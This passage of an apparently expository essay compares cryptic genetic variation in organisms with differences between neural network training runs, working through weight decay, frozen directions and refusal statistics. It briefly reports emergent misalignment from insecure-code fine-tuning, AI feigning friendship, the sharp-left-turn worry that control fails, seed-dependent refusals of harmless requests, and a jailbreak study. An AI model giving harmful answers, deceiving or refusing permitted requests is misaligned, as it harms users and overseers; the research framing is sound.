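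The version in which every run failed complicates the distinction, because the correct rule would also have answered all the training questions, but no run found it. Runs can share a failure because the training data reward the wrong cue, or because the training recipe always leads to the same one of several cues that fit the data. Agreement between seeds therefore does not prove that only one rule fit the data.

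In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found both shared and run-specific failures in the same reward models. These networks score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use the scores to improve the language model, which shifts its answers away from those used to train the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five base models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. On a summarization task, for example, the largest averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the researchers used one reward model to pick the best of many answers, reward models built on other base models gave those answers significantly lower scores than it did.

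Combining the scores of five reward models reduced the errors that only some of them made. It did not remove the errors that all five shared, such as giving a high score to a long answer that failed to address the question. Combining models can therefore help only with failures that vary between models because training underspecifies their behavior.

### Repeated training on images and speech

The best-known measurements come from the 2020 first version of the paper by D'Amour and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The runs averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With the usual ImageNet test size of 50,000 images, independent errors could account for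 a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the spread on pixelated photographs must reflect real differences between the runs.

The spread had grown 24-fold, but it was still small next to the 56-point fall in average accuracy. A run two standard deviations above the average would have recognized only about a quarter of the pixelated images, so most of the failure was common to all the runs. Some of it may be due to the information that pixelation destroys rather than to a wrong cue.

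Chance makes runs look more different than they are, particularly on small test sets. Jordan derived a correction for this. For n test images, the estimated variance in true error between runs is

V = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(error on image i) ],

where the variances are taken over runs. The sum is the variance that would remain if every run had the same true accuracy and made its errors independently. For CIFAR-10, this correction reduced the standard deviation from about 0.15 points to 0.033. In 1,000 runs of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet, the corrected value was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for a collection of sketches. The increase thus survives the correction, and Jordan describes its cause as unknown.

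Longer training made the CIFAR-10 runs more alike. The corrected standard deviation was 0.52 points after four passes through the data and 0.033 points in runs of 64 passes. Stabilizing selection similarly reduces variation in a population's visible traits. In both cases, we cannot tell from the reduced variation what happens to differences that have no effect in the usual conditions.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found an even sharper contrast in speech recognition. They took Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recognizer built on a language model, and trained it further on 460 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, using six different seeds. All six runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. The runs' word error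 rates, roughly the transcription errors per hundred words, differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings.

Common Voice is also harder, and error rates tend to vary more on harder material. Ginjala and colleagues therefore divided the standard deviation on each collection by its average error rate. The result was 1.1 percent for easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7 percent for harder ones and 18.6 percent for Common Voice. Difficulty explains part of the increase, but the change of source appears to explain most of it. Error rates from three runs of a version with 8 billion weights also differed more on Common Voice, by up to 2.66 points compared with 0.06 on LibriSpeech.

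The run with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so a designer who chose a run by its LibriSpeech score would have picked the worst of the six for Common Voice. All six were within 0.04 points of one another on LibriSpeech, so coming first there means very little, and the reversal is not evidence that doing well on familiar speech harms performance elsewhere. Teney and colleagues conclude more generally that, without further assumptions, in-distribution scores cannot identify the model that will do best out-of-distribution, although the two scores often rise together across models of different quality.

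The six runs also differed in how much their error rates varied between groups of speakers. Ginjala and colleagues' main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest error rates of any ethnic group, divided by the overall error rate. They compared the effect of the seed with that of audio compression, which determines how much detail reaches the language model. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3 percent. For the corresponding gaps by gender and age, compression mattered far more than the seed.

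More varied training data weakened the seed's influence on fairness. Ginjala and colleagues increased the training set from 460 to 960 hours by adding more difficult recordings. Changing the seed produced more spread in fairness than compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours. Quantity alone probably does not explain this drop, because an earlier increase from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had widened the spread between seeds. A test of variety with the number of recordings held constant gave a similar but inconclusive result.

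The improvement was also uneven. For the ethnicity gap, two single runs had to differ by more than 0.30 at 460 hours, and by more than 0.28 at 960 hours, before the difference exceeded the variation between seeds. At 960 hours the seed still affected this gap more than compression did, but by a much smaller margin, because the effect of compression had grown.

### Evidence from language models

Training a large language model from scratch many times is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually study small models or vary the seed only during fine-tuning, when a trained model is trained further on narrower data.

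Ordinary language modeling seems fairly stable across random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined ten seeds across five model sizes and found that, with some exceptions, the results changed little. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next token, a word or part of a word. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. After a period of divergence, the larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. The difference between frequent and infrequent tokens fits the part of the definition of cryptic variation that concerns rare conditions, because training has fewer chances to correct differences that show up only with rare words. It does not test distribution shift,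 since rare words are still in-distribution.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report clearer divergence among small models trained from hundreds of seeds to add numbers. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the tests had 40. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, so an average over the runs may not describe any of them. Whether the runs split this way depended on model size. Models with a single layer all failed on the longer numbers despite perfect accuracy on problems like those in training, while most of the largest models succeeded.

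For larger models, some of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them on 240 unrelated prompts with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and another three with only one.

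A statistically significant result for one seed and not the other does not show that the seeds differ. In Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. Only the larger drop was statistically significant. Two runs are also too few to estimate how much results vary between seeds.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such hidden differences and found little sign of them. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. If runs that fit this advice equally well could differ in their broader behavior, some run should have been better aligned on unrelated questions than another run with a similar or higher training loss. The differences they found were small and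 shrank as they tested more questions, which suggests that much of the apparent variation was measurement noise. Training loss mostly predicted misalignment on the unrelated questions. Because they varied the training schedule and not the seed, their result does not rule out differences between seeds.

Other fine-tuning studies report large variation between runs without showing that it was hidden on familiar inputs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread across three seeds of one recipe for a model with 35 billion weights was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or the recipe. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The comparison did not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, so the differences may have been visible on familiar ones too. In *Safety for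 Whom?* (2026), changing the seed changed the share of harmless requests that a model refused by up to 8 percentage points.

### The same pattern from different causes

Experiments on images, speech, grammar and arithmetic show that identically trained networks can behave alike on inputs similar to their training data but diverge on others. They do not show how often this happens, because researchers tend to choose unfamiliar conditions that they expect to cause trouble. The increase in variation could be much smaller across a broader sample of conditions, just as the pooled studies of organisms found no general increase.

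Even a clear pattern in both networks and organisms does not show that it has the same cause in both. The epidemic model has two adjustable numbers and no genes, mutations or offspring, yet fits that agree on early cases produce different forecasts. Hermisson and Wagner's model of gene effects has a similar structure. When a process constrains only what happens in one set of conditions, differences that matter only in other conditions can remain.

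The number of such differences that gradient descent leaves in a network depends on their source and on how training affects them. In flies, mutation produces them over many generations. Ginjala and colleagues' six speech recognizers started from identical weights and probably came to differ mainly because they were trained on the same recordings in different orders.

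## What gradient training and natural selection do to differences they cannot see

Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can correct a difference that has no effect in familiar conditions. In a population, mutation keeps adding such differences. Ordinary gradient training leaves existing ones unchanged, but weight decay, which is commonly added to training, erases them.

### A population and a two-weight network

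Take a trait that varies genetically among flies only in the heat, and let V(t) be the genetic variance that a heat wave would reveal in generation t. As long as the weather stays normal, two processes determine V. Mutation adds an amount Vₘ in each generation. Genetic drift removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ), because some variants disappear when their carriers happen to leave no offspring. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population that would drift as fast as the real one. Together they give

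V(t+1) = V(t) · (1 − 1/(2Nₑ)) + Vₘ.

*Archaic introgression and the distribution of shared variation under stabilizing selection* uses a rule of this form with a further factor for selection, which drops out here because selection has nothing to act on. For a population that starts without any hidden variation, the rule leads to

V(t) = 2NₑVₘ (1 − e^(−t/2Nₑ)).

Geneticists usually express Vₘ as a fraction of the environmental variance, the variation that remains among genetically identical individuals. Walsh's (2016) lecture notes on population genetics put the typical fraction at about 1/1,000. *The rate of polygenic mutation* (Lynch, 1988) surveyed fruit flies, flour beetles, mice and several crops, and found values from about 1/10,000 to 1/20.

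With Nₑ = 1,000 and Vₘ = 0.001, the hidden variance reaches 0.79 after 1,000 generations and gets halfway to its limit of 2 after about 1,400. At that limit, genetic differences would account for two thirds of the trait's total variance in the heat, if the environmental variance there is 1. A population ten times as large would have a limit ten times as high, but its hidden variance would take ten times as long to get halfway there.

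Selection would keep the variance lower if the trait also varied in normal weather. The same paper on introgression gives an approximation for that case,

V ≈ 4μVₛ / (1 + Vₛ/(Nₑa²)),

where μ is the number of new mutations per generation in one set of chromosomes that affect the trait, a² is their average squared effect, and Vₛ is larger the weaker the stabilizing selection. Setting μ = 0.01 and a² = 0.05 gives the same supply of mutations as before, since Vₘ = 2μa² = 0.001. With Vₛ = 20, the variance settles at 0.57 instead of 2. The difference between 0.57 and 2 is variation that only the absence of selection allows to build up.

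Now take a network with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training example. The slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is

∂L/∂w₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ · x₂ᵢ = 0,

where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the penalty on example i with respect to the prediction. Gradient descent therefore never moves w₂, which keeps its random starting value to the end of training. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1 across runs, then predictions for an input with x₂ = 3 have a standard deviation of 3, even though all the runs agree perfectly on the training data.

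Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the examples are. With a fraction of 0.001, 5,000 steps multiply the starting value of w₂ by 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067. The predictions at x₂ = 3 then have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

| Generations or steps | Hidden variance in the population | Variance of predictions, plain gradient descent | Variance of predictions, with weight decay |
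|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.84 | 9 | 0.0004 |

Arbitrary choices, such as the starting spread of the weights, affect the sizes of these numbers but not the direction in which they change over time. Hidden variance rises in the population, stays constant under plain gradient descent and falls under weight decay.

A single formula shows why. Suppose that each training step shrinks w₂ by a fraction d and adds random noise with variance s². The variance of w₂ across runs then follows

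V(t+1) = (1 − d)² V(t) + s²,

which has the same form as the rule for the population. Drift corresponds to the shrinkage d and mutation to the noise s². Plain gradient descent has d = 0 and s² = 0, while weight decay makes d positive and leaves s² at 0. Training does contain randomness, because each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, but this adds no noise to w₂. Every example has x₂ = 0, so every possible batch gives w₂ a slope of exactly zero.

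*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) identifies the same missing ingredient, starting from biology. Grimmer found that ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an asexual population once a particular kind of noise is added. In the simplest case, where the spread of the simulated subpopulation stays constant, this noise has the same variance at every step and in every direction, including directions that don't affect fitness. Hidden differences would build up in a network trained with this noise, which standard training recipes leave out.

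According to premise 2, differences without effects persist and build up. In the two-weight network under plain gradient descent, they persist but do not build up, so any hidden variance such networks have at the end of training was already there at the start.

### Directions without learning

In real training data, an input is rarely always zero, but more often some combination of inputs never varies. Suppose x₁ measures how much grass is in a photograph and x₂ how cow-like the animal's shape is, and the two are equal in every training photograph. The correct output for a typical cow, with x₁ = x₂ = 1, is 2. Gradient descent then always changes the weights w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so it can correct their sum but leaves their difference unchanged.

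One run starts at w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = −0.3, and training adds 0.7 to both, giving 1.6 and 0.4. Another starts at −0.5 and 0.7, and training adds 0.9 to both, giving 0.4 and 1.6. Both now output 2 for a cow on grass. For a cow on a beach, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first outputs 0.4 and the second 1.6. The first relies more on grass than the second because they started with different weights.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the general case for a network with a single layer of weights. They described the weights by coordinates zᵢ along the directions in which the training inputs vary. Leaving aside errors in the training answers, each coordinate follows

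τ dzᵢ/dt = λᵢ (z̄ᵢ − zᵢ),

where z̄ᵢ is the correct value, τ sets the speed of learning and λᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary in direction i. The distance to the correct value shrinks in proportion to e^(−λᵢt/τ). If λᵢ is zero, this factor stays at 1 forever and the coordinate keeps its starting value. Advani and Saxe call the set of all such directions a frozen subspace. A network with more weights than examples must have one: with 100 weights and 50 examples, at least 50 directions are frozen.

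Slow directions, in which the inputs vary only a little, fall between frozen and ordinary ones. Suppose x₂ is 1 in one example out of a thousand and 0 in the rest, so its average square is 0.001. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, the error in w₂ shrinks by about one part in 10,000 at each step. After 5,000 steps, 61 percent of the error remains, and after 50,000, less than 1 percent. Longer training would therefore make runs more alike on rare inputs, but not on inputs that never occur. This may be part of the reason why Jordan's image classifiers grew more alike with longer training, and why language models from different seeds agreed later on rare words than on common ones.

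Advani and Saxe also calculated how much error the frozen directions cause on new inputs. Each contributes an amount proportional to

σ_w² + σ₀²,

where σ_w² is the variance of the correct weights and σ₀² that of the starting weights. Starting from small weights reduces σ₀² almost to nothing, much as weight decay does later in training. Neither method reduces σ_w², because the correct value is missing from the training data.

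Suppose the correct value of w₂ in the two-weight network is 2, so that x₂ = 3 should add 6 to the output. Under plain gradient descent, w₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across runs. The average squared error at x₂ = 3 is then 45, of which 36 comes from the missing 6 and 9 from the spread between runs. Weight decay removes the 9 but leaves the 36, so it reduces the error by only a fifth. The runs now agree with one another but are all wrong in the same way, so weight decay has in effect turned an underspecified failure into a structural one.

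Weight decay also worsens the fit on familiar inputs, because it shrinks useful weights too. In *Minnorm training*, Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018) write the penalized loss as the ordinary loss plus (γ/2) Σ w², so the penalty pulls each weight toward zero with strength γw. A weight that matters settles where this pull balances the slope of the ordinary loss. If the best value of w₁ is 2, the average of x₁² is 1, the step size is 0.1 and decay removes 0.001 of the weight per step, w₁ settles at 1.98. The decay that wipes out w₂ thus shrinks w₁ by only 1 percent, because the data keep restoring w₁ but not w₂.

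To avoid even this drawback, Bansal and colleagues proposed a training method designed to find the smallest weights that fit every example exactly. In multilayer networks with no nonlinear steps between layers, the method removed the starting weights from the frozen directions. The networks then performed as well on new data as networks from which the researchers had deleted those directions by hand.

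Weights that add nothing to performance disappear under weight decay. Without it, gradient descent preserves them more faithfully than a population preserves a neutral mutation, which drift may remove at any time. These results partly answer Ng and Kinjo's remark that machine learning has no counterpart to cryptic variation because such weights tend to disappear.

### Differences that decay does not remove

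In the two-weight example, small starting weights and a little weight decay make all runs of a recipe agree. Runs of real networks often disagree, largely because of how their layers interact. Advani and Saxe point out that the coordinates in a single-layer network learn independently, whereas those in deep networks affect each other.

With a second layer added to the example, a hidden unit computes h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and the network outputs b·h. Gradient descent still does not change a₂ when x₂ is always 0 in training. But the effect of x₂ on the output is now b·a₂, and training changes b because b also carries the signal from x₁. If the correct effect of x₁ is 4 and all three weights start at 0.5, gradient descent raises a₁ and b together until both are 2. This increases the effect of x₂ from 0.25 to 1, although x₂ was 0 in every training example. Gradient descent can thus amplify a hidden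 difference without responding to it, so "preserves" is too simple a description for deep networks.

The final effect of x₂ also depends on how a run balances b and a₁. Training requires only that b·a₁ = 4, and a run that starts with a large b and a small a₁ may end near b = 4 and a₁ = 1. With a₂ still at 0.5, the effect of x₂ is then 2 instead of 1. Bansal and colleagues study the simplest case of this freedom, a chain in which the output is w₂w₁x and the correct product is 1. The solutions form a curve that includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). They all give the same output for every input in this chain, but the choice among them matters once another input passes through only one of the two weights, as x₂ does above.

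Weight decay would shrink a₂ here too, and would pull the chain toward the points with the smallest weights. There are two such points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and decay penalizes them equally. Both compute the same function in the chain, but in larger, nonlinear networks, separate solutions with similarly small weights can rely on different features of the input. Once a network has settled into one of these solutions, its training error is close to zero, so there is little gradient to move it toward another, and the need to fit the data keeps the weights it uses in place. In the grammar experiment by Qin and colleagues, some runs settled on a rule about word order and others on the correct rule, which shows that runs of the same training recipe can reach such separate solutions.

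Data order can decide which solution a run reaches. Each training step computes the gradient at the current weights, so changing the first batch also changes the update from the second. If a single-layer network can fit all its examples exactly and takes small enough steps, the order doesn't affect the final weights, because the data determine some coordinates and the rest never move. In a deep network, an early batch may tip the weights toward one solution, which later batches refine. This may be how Ginjala and colleagues' speech recognizers came to differ. Data order is the closest thing in ordinary training to a continuing supply of random change. Unlike mutation, it acts through the training examples, so it can only change weights that affect the network's output on them.

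The randomness of the batches may also favor some solutions over others. Machine-learning researchers call a solution flat if the training loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from it. Noise in the weights barely raises the loss in a flat region, but in a steep valley it raises the loss sharply and can push the weights out, so noisy training may drift toward flatter solutions. Grimmer describes a 2023 paper by Kucharavy and colleagues, who derived stochastic gradient descent as the limiting case of a standard model of mutation and selection. They compared flat solutions to "survival of the flattest", an effect that biologists had found in self-copying computer programs. At high mutation rates, programs that tolerated mutations well displaced more fragile programs that reproduced faster.

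For the chain, with a loss of ½(1 − w₁w₂)², the steepness of the valley at any solution is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) but about 16 at (4, 0.25), so the flattest solutions also have the smallest weights. Noise that makes training drift toward flatter solutions would therefore bring runs closer together, as weight decay does.

A preference for flat solutions would not help in frozen directions. In the two-weight network, the training loss is flat with respect to w₂ at every value of w₂, so flatness does not favor any value. A flat solution is robust to changes in its weights as long as the inputs stay familiar. In the simulations Ng and Kinjo reviewed, robustness to mutation even went along with more hidden variation.

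### Why selection needs variation

Hidden variation can help a population adapt because selection can only act on differences that already exist. The standard equation for the response to selection, due to the geneticist Russell Lande, is

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values in a population and Δz̄ is its change in one generation. The selection gradient β, as Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain, points in the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. G is a table of the additive genetic variances of the traits and of the covariances between them. Compare the basic step of gradient descent, in which θ stands for all the weights:

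Δθ = −η∇L.

Both equations multiply a slope by something that converts it into movement. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats them as two cases of one law,

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where f is the force toward better performance, M a table that scales the force in each direction, b a bias such as momentum, and ξ noise. In a population, M is the variation that happens to exist. In machine learning, the designer chooses M, directly or through the choice of algorithm, and for plain gradient descent it is simply the step size η in every direction.

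Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 0.4 and a covariance of 0.3, so that individuals with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other. If selection favors an increase in both, with a selection gradient of β = (0.1, 0.1), each rises by 0.07 per generation. If selection is just as strong but favors an increase in the first and a decrease in the second, each changes by only 0.01. The population moves seven times as fast in the direction in which its members differ more. If selection acts on only one trait, the other moves with it. In a direction without any genetic variance, the population doesn't move, however strong the selection. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would take equally large steps on equally steep slopes, whatever their direction.

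When the environment changes, hidden variation becomes part of G. In the first example, the population's hidden variance had reached 0.79. If the heat becomes permanent and favors a higher value of the trait with β = 0.1, the population's average rises by 0.079 in the first generation. A population descended from a single recent ancestor, with only one generation's worth of mutations, has G = 0.001, so its average rises by only 0.0001. This initial response is almost 800 times slower, which could determine whether the population survives.

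A network can adapt without existing variation. If its developers add examples in which x₂ is not zero, the slope with respect to w₂ is no longer zero, and w₂ starts to change in that same step. This works with a single network, whether or not earlier runs ended with the same value of w₂. Hidden variation among organisms can therefore harm individuals while being useful to the population. Variation between training runs has no comparable use in gradient descent, which doesn't draw on differences between networks to improve one of them.

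### Gene networks with spare connections

Genes regulate one another in large circuits, which resemble neural networks more closely than the separately acting genes considered so far. In a 2026 article on generalization, Frank expects large systems to cope well with novelty but gives a reason why they should sometimes fail. Frank argues that if past environments varied mostly in one direction, selection tuned an organism's circuits in that direction and left others poorly tuned. A new environment that differs in one of those other directions then exposes the poor tuning. The poorly tuned directions correspond in biology to the slow or frozen directions of Advani and Saxe.

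According to Frank, error on new inputs is worst in systems with just enough adjustable parts to fit their past, a point machine-learning researchers call the interpolation threshold. A system at the threshold needs every part to reproduce its past exactly, including the accidents, so it has none left to separate lasting patterns from coincidences. Adding parts beyond the threshold makes the error fall again, which is called double descent. Two of Frank's reasons are that simple solutions fill larger regions of the space of possible settings, so learning is more likely to land in one, and that a larger system spreads its error over many directions.

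If a network has one untrained weight of size 1, an input of size 3 in that weight's direction changes the output by 3. If the same sum of squares is spread across 100 untrained weights of size 0.1, an input of size 3 along any one of their directions changes the output by only 0.3. An input of the same size that lines up with all 100 weights would still change the output by 3, but few inputs line up that way.

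If Frank is right, the likeness between organisms and networks supports premise 5 and undermines the conclusion. Both would contain many settings that the past left undetermined, and having so many would make most novel conditions less harmful. But his application to biology is a theoretical proposal without new data. It predicts, for instance, that yeast will generalize better than bacteria and that old regulatory circuits will be less brittle than recent ones. He also notes that biology tends to penalize complexity less strongly than classical statistics does through penalties such as weight decay. Because such penalties would soften the effect of the threshold, evolved circuits may show it in full.

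### The dispute over evolution as a guide to AI

Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether we can learn anything about trained systems from evolution. They mostly discuss goals and sudden gains in ability rather than hidden variation, but both sides rely on claims about how selection and gradient descent work.

The case for a close resemblance can take a mathematical form. Suppose a parent's genome is a list of continuous numbers x, and it leaves two offspring, x + m₁ and x + m₂, with tiny mutations that are equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two survives to become the next parent. If fitness is a fixed function F of the genome, the chance that the first survives is about ½ + c∇F·(m₁ − m₂), where c is the strength of selection. Averaged over all possible mutations, the genome then moves by

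2cσ²∇F

per generation, where σ² is the variance of a mutation in each direction. This is a step of gradient ascent on fitness, or of gradient descent on its negative.

Real populations meet none of these conditions. Genomes are made of discrete letters and change in length, mutations can have large effects, fitness depends on what other organisms are doing, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Larger populations with thoroughly shuffled genes can give the same average result, but only if fitness stays fixed and mutations stay tiny.

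Even where the conditions hold, selection matches gradient descent only on average. In a direction that doesn't affect fitness, the average movement is zero, but each surviving offspring still carries a random mutation, and these changes accumulate over many generations. Gradient descent doesn't move a weight that has no effect on performance. So even if the two processes are equivalent in directions that affect performance, that doesn't support premise 5, which is about the other directions.

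Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that training a system to behave in some way does not determine what it will want. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes natural selection and gradient descent as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior. But it also identifies differences between them. Natural selection has to fit all the information it accumulates about building a brain into a genome of 3 billion DNA letters, about 750 megabytes, and gains only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for each of billions or trillions of weights on every batch.

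Yudkowsky and Soares infer that natural selection favors simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Selection may find a few genes that make an animal genuinely friendly more easily than a complete guide to feigning friendship, whereas gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns. They therefore expect gradient descent to produce different results even in an identical environment, and advise care with biological analogies. Gradient descent's wider information channel limits hidden differences by letting training data determine far more about a network than selection can determine about a brain, but a network also has so many weights that the data can leave more of them undetermined.

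Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the analogy more thoroughly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he responds to the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many new areas at once while the methods for controlling their aims fail. Supporters of this prediction often point to humans, whose abilities quickly outgrew anything evolution had built into them. Pope replies that selection slowly adjusts genomes, while each genome builds a brain that learns for itself. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died, until culture allowed people to pass some of it on. AI developers don't train systems in this wasteful way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden gain in abilities.

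He draws a general rule from this. If we know the mechanism behind an effect in evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, the effect is no evidence about AI. Hidden variation only partly passes this test. Neither process acts on differences that have no effect, but networks lack the steady supply of mutations that makes such differences accumulate in populations.

Another of Pope's points is harder to reconcile with the argument from organisms. He denies that ancestral and modern humans are one trained system in two environments, because a modern person's brain learns in modern surroundings from birth, which makes it a new training run on different data. The organisms whose hidden variation biologists have measured were also exposed to new conditions while they were growing. Waddington heated pupae while their wings were still developing, and a finished wing would not have lost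 a vein. Walter and colleagues planted seeds on the volcano, Johansson and colleagues raised damselfly larvae under foreign day lengths, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew their yeast in the drug. Distribution shift, by contrast, gives new inputs to a network that has already been trained.

This suggests a different way of matching the parts. Some writers on AI hold that evolution corresponds mainly to designing a learning algorithm, with the genome specifying the brain's layout, its learning rules and what it finds rewarding. Gradient descent then corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Those who think genes specify much of the mind directly would match the parts differently. On the first view, the counterpart of a fly's genotype is a training recipe, not a set of trained weights, and cryptic variation would be differences between recipes that produce equally good models from the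 usual data but different ones from new data. Developers who compare recipes only on familiar data would leave such differences in place, just as selection does.

The fly experiments would then be a guide to what happens when developers train on new data, but much less of a guide to how a finished model responds to unfamiliar inputs. This is a more serious problem for the original argument than the missing mutations, because the argument's conclusion is about finished models. Experiments on networks do show that finished models can diverge.

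Another proposal compares training with selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders, like developers, choose which behavior to reward and in which surroundings, and dogs bred to live with people seldom attack people unprompted. But breeders depend on random variation and must wait generations, while gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the training outputs at each step. Breeders can also select only on differences that appear under the conditions they choose. In Waddington's laboratory, for example, selection could act on the variants for a broken vein once he heated the pupae.

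## One trained model and a population of individuals

Selection, whether by breeders or in nature, requires individuals that differ genetically. If Waddington had heated a thousand genetically identical flies, he could have measured how one genotype responds to heat, but breeding from the crossveinless ones would have changed almost nothing. Cryptic genetic variation is a property of a population, because a single genotype has only its own response to each condition.

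The copies of a deployed AI model are like those identical flies. A company may serve one model to millions of users, and every copy has the same weights. Premise 3, in which individuals that looked alike diverge in new conditions, therefore does not directly apply to the copies. They can still answer the same request differently, because a language model normally picks each token at random from probabilities it has computed, but this within-model variation does not come from differences in weights. The fly population corresponds to the possible runs of the recipe, of which the developer usually completes only one.

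### Variation between runs and within a model

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the two kinds of variation. Let Y be 1 if a model refuses a certain request and 0 if it complies, and let p be the probability of refusal, which depends on the training run. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[ p(1 − p) ],

where the variance and the average on the right are taken over runs. The term Var(p), or B for short, is the variation between runs. The other term, W, is the average variation within a model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same law to separate differences between test questions from the randomness of a model's answers to each one.

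Suppose that half of all runs of a "divided" recipe produce a model that refuses the request 90 percent of the time, and the other half produce one that refuses it 10 percent of the time. The average refusal rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each run's rate is 0.4 from the average, so B = 0.4² = 0.16, and W = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Under a "uniform" recipe, every run produces a model that refuses half the time. The total variance is again 0.25, but B = 0 and W = 0.25.

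A single answer from each of many runs would not distinguish these recipes, but users of one deployed model could tell them apart by repeating a request. Two answers to the same request agree 82 percent of the time under the divided recipe (0.9² + 0.1²) and only 50 percent of the time under the uniform one. A model from the divided recipe is fairly consistent, and B measures its developer's uncertainty before training. The first answer removes much of that uncertainty. If the finished model refuses once, the probability that it is one of the 90-percent models rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

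Hidden differences between training runs are thus a poor reason to expect any one model to behave erratically. If new conditions reveal such differences, the developer may be unable to predict how a model will behave, but that model may still behave the same way every time.

To estimate B, researchers have to train repeatedly and also question each model repeatedly. If they take K answers from each run, the observed refusal rates vary between runs by

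B + W/K.

With K = 20, this comes to 0.1645 for the divided recipe and 0.0125 for the uniform one. The uniform recipe's runs therefore appear to differ slightly, although they are all alike. For the largest models, B is mostly unknown because repeated training is too expensive, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes.

Random variation can look like a difference between runs, depending on how researchers summarize each run. For *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents to pick up a ball in a grid world, using 30 seeds for each of two network designs, and then replayed every agent three times with its weights frozen. Randomness in the replays accounted for 76 percent of the variance between seeds in one common summary, a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent has learned the task. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two designs would take about a hundred seeds with this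 verdict, but only about ten with the final success rate. A report that some runs passed a test and others failed is therefore weak evidence of hidden differences unless someone has repeated the test on the same weights.

A single model's refusals appear to vary only modestly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models with 7 to 12 billion weights 876 harmful requests and collected 20 answers to each, at four levels of sampling randomness. Another model sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, the category changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. Counting any change is a sensitive criterion, since a model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of deviating at least once in 20 answers. On average, about 94 to 96 percent of a request's 20 answers fell into the same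 category. Some of the changes came from the labeling rather than the model.

### Models with a shared history

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured refusals across enough training runs to compare the effect of the run with the effect of the data. They started from 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of text and filtering. For every recipe, they took three one-billion-weight models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

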